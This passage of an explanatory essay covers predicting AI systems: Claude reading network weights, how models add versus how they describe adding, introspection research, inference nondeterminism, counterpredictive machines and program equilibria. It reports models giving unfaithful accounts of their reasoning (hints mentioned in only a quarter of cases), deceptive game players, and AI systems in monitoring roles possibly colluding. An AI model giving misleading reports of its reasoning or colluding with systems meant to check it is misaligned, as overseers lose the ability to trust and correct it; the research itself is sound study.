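| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs renumbered | CIFAR-10, with the classes in the wrong places | 72% |
| Nothing usable: CIFAR-10 weights, scrambled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | Handwritten digits | 80–85% |
| Photographs of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45–60% |
| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

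In the renumbered network, Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. These were the vehicles, but Claude described them as animals, which have those numbers in the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It had found a real pattern in the last layer but taken the meanings of the outputs from memory. In the satellite network, it found a feature for greenness linked to one output and concluded that the output meant "frog", when it meant trees.

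Claude was good at small calculations. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps, which was exactly right. But it acknowledged in its replies that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, and several claims it based on partial tracing were false. Ahmed did not test whether Claude could work out a network's output for a given input. He notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader, and that his results don't refute the results for Astra.

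*Weight Oracles* (2026) reports a test of that on a far smaller scale. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the output of a one-layer transformer from its weights and a four-word input. The model succeeded only when the researchers broke the computation into explicit steps. According to Ahmed's summary, this version was up to 99 per cent accurate, with ordinary code doing the operations that involved no weights. The researchers concluded that the difficulty was in putting the steps together, not in getting access to the weights. The successful version therefore amounts to running the transformer, with a language model doing part of the arithmetic.

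### How a language model adds, and how it describes adding

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 and promote an answer ending in 5. Together the two pathways gave 95. But when the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

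The description would be correct for many people, and the model presumably learned it from their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson made the same criticism of shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings. An observer who believed the description would correctly predict the answer, 95, but would mispredict the results of almost any experiment on the model's internal workings.

Researchers who have every weight don't fully agree on how language models add either. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three medium-sized models place numbers on a helix, a set of circles combined with a straight line, and add by a method like the one in Nanda's network. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and described a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond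 to a simple pattern such as an answer within a certain range. Both accounts could be right if these neurons carry out the trigonometry.

When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps are part of the computation, because the model uses them as input for the text that follows. This makes them better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, but they can still omit things that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

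### Predicting oneself

A model might still contain information about itself that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether the second character of their reply to a prompt would be a vowel. They then trained a different model on the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

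The models may have done this by working out their reply internally and then reporting one feature of it. That would be a kind of execution, and it would explain why long replies were too difficult. If so, anyone with the weights can do better by running the model and reading the reply.

Later studies disagree about how general the advantage is. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe internal computations, such as what a feature responds to, and found that a model learned to explain its own computations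 better than a different model did, even a more capable one. Training may account for the difference, since Binder's and Li's teams trained their models for the task and Song's team did not.

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) adapted studies of how people weigh the features of a choice. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats according to randomly generated preferences, without stating the preferences in words. The model could then report with some accuracy how much weight it gave each feature, and practice at reporting made its reports more accurate. Because the preferences were random, the model could not have inferred them from common beliefs about what people want.

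Another approach is to alter a model's internal activity and test whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as loudness, to a model's internal signals and asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the pattern was added at the most effective strength, with very few false alarms. Such reports are therefore informative when the model names a concept, but its failure to name one is weak evidence that none was added.

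In Ahmed's 2026 experiment, one of Claude's reports was both right and useful. Claude said that the weights showed which outputs went together, but that telling cat from dog relied on the standard CIFAR-10 order. Ahmed's test of a renumbered network in a separate session supports this. In that session, though, Claude wrongly concluded that the groups matched the standard order. Barez and colleagues list the idea that models have privileged access to themselves among the field's core hypotheses, and separately discuss how to check what models report.

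### The same weights and the same prompt

Running a copy of a language model does not always predict its output exactly. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users can set the randomness to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable word, but even then the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

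In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the randomness to zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

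The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up millions of products, and the order of addition slightly changes the results. This usually makes no difference to the output, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on a different text.

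On a given machine, the order isn't random. He and colleagues found that it depended mainly on how many requests the server processed together, because the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Other people's requests are therefore an input the user can't see, like processor timing in a parallel chess engine. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, could alter a reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 9 percentage points and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

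An observer who wants to predict the exact reply needs to know the weights, the prompt, the software, the hardware and the batch size. Software rewritten by He's team removes the need to know the batch size, because it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size is. With this software, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

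## Programs and people that learn of the prediction

With software like He's, anyone can predict a language model's exact reply by running a copy on the same prompt. But the copy must receive the same input as the original, which can be impossible when that input includes the prediction. A system that reacts to forecasts about itself can make every one of them wrong, even if it contains no randomness and everyone knows how it works.

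### A machine that defies its forecast

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone types in a forecast of which light will flash next, the box flashes the other one. Two lines describe the whole mechanism, but no forecast typed into the box can come true. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2010) puts this as an equation. If P is the forecast and A is what the box does, a correct forecast requires P = A. The box makes A = not-P, so the forecaster would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution.

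Anyone can easily predict the box if they keep the prediction from it. A bystander who sees the forecaster type "red" knows that green will flash. The forecaster knows this too, and can write "green" on paper before she types "red". Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggested putting a prediction in a sealed envelope, or sending it encrypted and handing over the key afterwards.

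Announcing a probability doesn't help. Suppose the box takes the forecaster's probability p for green, and flashes green if p is below one half and red otherwise. Whatever she announces, she will have given the colour that flashes a probability of at most one half, so her logarithmic score can't be better than −1, the score for a blind guess.

### The debate over prediction and determinism

Laplace's intelligence should be able to predict everything, including this box, so philosophers have asked what would happen if it had to type in its forecast. Karl Popper came close to this question in 1950, when he argued that no predictor could fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeys classical physics. One of his arguments was that a predictor can't hold a complete description of itself that also covers its own act of describing. In another, he used Gödel's work to find a question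 about a computer's own consistency, and claimed that the computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a computer built to return an error message to every mathematical question could easily predict its own response.

Donald MacKay applied the problem to people from 1960. If a scientist calculates what a man will choose and then tells him, this changes the state of his brain, and the calculation may no longer hold. MacKay held that a prediction is true only if it would stay true whether or not the man heard and believed it. By this standard, no prediction of a free choice is true in advance, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers think the standard is far too strict. If an envelope contains the prediction that a man will order tea, and he orders tea without reading it, the prediction was true, even if he would have ordered coffee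 after reading it.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person can defeat a prediction without being told it. Suppose a man wants to avoid being predicted, and has the same information and computing power as the predictor. He can repeat the predictor's calculation, see the result and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. If the predictor expected this and reversed its prediction, the man would repeat the reversal as well and again do the opposite.

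David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this argument assumes the predictor and the man can both finish their calculations in time. Each has to work out the other's calculations as part of his own. Suppose that following another party's calculation always takes more steps than the calculation itself. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps before the deadline and the man can do 900, only the predictor finishes, and his prediction is correct. If the man can do 1,100, the predictor runs out of time and can only guess. For both to finish, each would have to do more steps than the other, which is impossible. There may be a fast enough predictor for every such man, and a fast enough man for every predictor, but it doesn't follow that any pair can both be fast enough for each other.

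Scriven could reply that the man puts off his choice until he has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then be given unlimited time too. If either the man or the predictor finished, the other could finish later, which would bring back the premise Lewis and Richardson rejected. So neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that an endless calculation is possible.

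Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to write down its prediction at a fixed moment, early enough for the other party to read it and react, so the predictor's speed no longer matters. Lewis and Richardson's reply therefore works against Scriven's reluctant subject, who has to calculate the prediction, but not against Ismael's box, which only has to read it.

### What follows for determinism

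The box can't be evidence against determinism, because it is a deterministic machine. Rummens and Cuypers compare a predictor inside the universe with an imaginary observer outside it. The laws and the starting state fix both what the inside predictor types and which light flashes. The outside observer can work out both, and the box can't react to that observer's prediction. The inside predictor has to produce a physical event that matches another physical event, and determinism doesn't ensure that the two will match.

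Sometimes a system's behaviour has to match the forecast. If a box flashes whatever colour somebody types as a forecast, every forecast comes true. Ismael gives a similar pair of questions for a machine that answers yes or no. It can't correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to give 'no'?", but if the question is about "yes" instead, either answer is correct. Most forecasts fall between these extremes. An astronomer's calculations exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but she can ignore it when she predicts the planet's position.

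Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the "paradox of predictability" isn't strictly a paradox. It is logically impossible for a perfect predictor to give its forecast to a working box of this kind, and a similar construction shows that no program can solve the halting problem. He still asks what would stop a predictor inside the universe from learning everything it needs. Ismael answers that, under relativity, light from a distant event may reach the box tomorrow without having reached the predictor today, so the predictor can never have all the information that fixes what the box will do.

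This explains why nobody inside the universe can match Laplace's intelligence, but it doesn't seem to explain what is odd about the box. A box on a laboratory table hardly depends on distant stars, and Dorst notes that an engineer could build one that tolerates small errors in what the predictor knows. He prefers the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including in the future. On that view, a predictor can't know all the laws before the box flashes.

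Izolda Takács claims that the paradox shows scientific determinism to be self-contradictory, whereas *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The prediction in the envelope supports the second position, except that some correct predictions can't be announced to the system they are about. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that no mischievous person would ever learn it.

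The paradox doesn't establish that people have free will either. The box acts contrary to every forecast, yet it isn't free in any interesting sense. Rummens and Cuypers also see no loss of freedom if a woman hears a forecast that she will help her neighbour mend a shed, and helps because she sees no reason not to.

### Public forecasts that come true

Unlike the box, a crowd can react gradually to a forecast. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can therefore be correct even if voters respond to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for economic forecasts.

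Suppose a newspaper announces that a share p of voters will turn out. The higher the figure, the more people decide that their own vote isn't needed, and actual turnout is 0.7 − 0.4p. If the paper announces 70 per cent, only 42 per cent vote. If it had announced 42 per cent, 53.2 per cent would have voted. A correct forecast has to satisfy

p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5. Only a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

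Simon's result holds even if the reaction isn't a straight line, as long as it is continuous. Turnout can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so if it changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some point. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as many prices, economists use the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem.

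The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make turnout jump. If 70 per cent of people vote when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 40 per cent vote when it is higher, no forecast is correct. Real turnout always changes in jumps, because it is a whole number of voters, but in a large electorate the jumps can be small enough for some forecast to be very nearly right. If there were only one voter, who always did the opposite of what was forecast, every forecast would be wrong, as with Ismael's box.

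To use the proof, the forecaster must also find out how people react. If turnout in the example were really 0.7 − 0.6p, a forecast of 50 per cent would be followed by a turnout of 40 per cent. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two opposite reactions to polls, the "bandwagon effect" of moving to the leading party and the "underdog effect" of moving to a trailing one. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

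Several different forecasts may also each come true if people believe them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank. If depositors hear that it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they hear that it is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. A forecaster whom everybody believes could therefore have a perfect record on banks without knowing anything about their accounts.

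### Programs that read each other's code

In some games, two systems predict each other. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

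In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each. A player who submits a different program instead makes the remaining copy defect, and so gets at most 1 point. Since neither player can gain by switching programs, game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, although the comment doesn't change what the program does.

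A comment in the opponent's code would not affect a program that ran that code. Suppose the program simulates how its opponent would play against it, then makes the same move. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if two copies meet, the first must run the second, which must run the first, and so on without end. The same regress arises between Scriven's predictor and his reluctant subject.

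*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Without the theorem, one might expect both to give up and defect, since each would seem to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

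Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if C has a proof, then C is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if C has a proof, then C", it can also prove C. The argument runs as follows:

1. Gödel showed how to write a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L has a proof, then C".
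2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "L has a proof". From this and L it can derive C. Therefore, if L has a proof, so does C.
3. By FairBot's code, if C has a proof, then C is true. Combining this with step 2 gives "if L has a proof, then C".
4. That is exactly what L says, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of L.
5. L has a proof, so by step 3, C is true. This completes a proof of C.

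Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. Real programs can't search forever, but Andrew Critch and colleagues proved a version of the result for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). Duclaux and colleagues wrote this theory in the proof assistant Lean.

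Caspar Oesterheld described a simpler solution in 2019. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points 5 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 1.2 points, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

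Both solutions predict what the opponent will do without a full account of its reasoning. They also settle which outcome occurs when two players both follow the rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate with me". The rule alone is equally consistent with mutual cooperation and mutual refusal, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

Neither solution made it easy to read the code of an unfamiliar opponent. Glass reports that in a 2013 tournament open to any program, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

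### Language models as players

Language models have since made it easier to write and interpret programs for these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for about 88 per cent of the strategies, and for about 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. These results are good evidence that the models could follow the code's logic, but the researchers got the correct answers simply by running the strategies for ten rounds.

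They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each player saw the opponent's code and wrote a new program. The first programs relied most on the opponent's code during play. Later ones relied more on the record of moves, and many were variants of "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Players instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

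Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate which kinds of player would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive players could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, players that simply maximised their own score displaced both. Players therefore won't necessarily cooperate, even if they can read code and interpret it well.

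Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do after reading another. One player received 60 units and had to either share them equally with the other or keep them all. The most successful strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping came last. When two copies of the winning strategy met, Claude decided that they would share, although its text allowed either outcome. The ranking depends on which nine strategies took part and on how a language model interprets them.

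Players often know less about each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent, and found that more information led to more cooperation. They consider this a possible danger because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperate could collude. Players may not need to see any code to cooperate, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead language models to do so.

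### People without source code

People have no source code to show each other. Someone can say "I will cooperate if you do", but the statement doesn't control her behaviour in the way a program's text does, and she may not know how she will choose. Glass remarks that we learn about a person's strategy through observation, analysis and summary. In practice, people judge one another mostly by their past behaviour.

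A record of past behaviour can support cooperation when people meet repeatedly, because anyone who defects can expect others to hold it against her. It protects people much less in a single meeting with a stranger, where FairBot can still cooperate. People partly make up for this with contracts and published rules, which state in advance what will happen if somebody breaks a promise. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions among the "programs" their theory covers. But people still have to carry out these rules, and an outsider has to judge whether they will.

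A person can also change her record because she knows that others will use it. A dishonest trader may deal fairly for years so that her customers will trust her with one large sum. Their forecasts could be calibrated until she takes the money, since nothing she had done would distinguish her from an honest trader. If she were a program, a customer who read the code carefully might find the condition that triggers the cheating.
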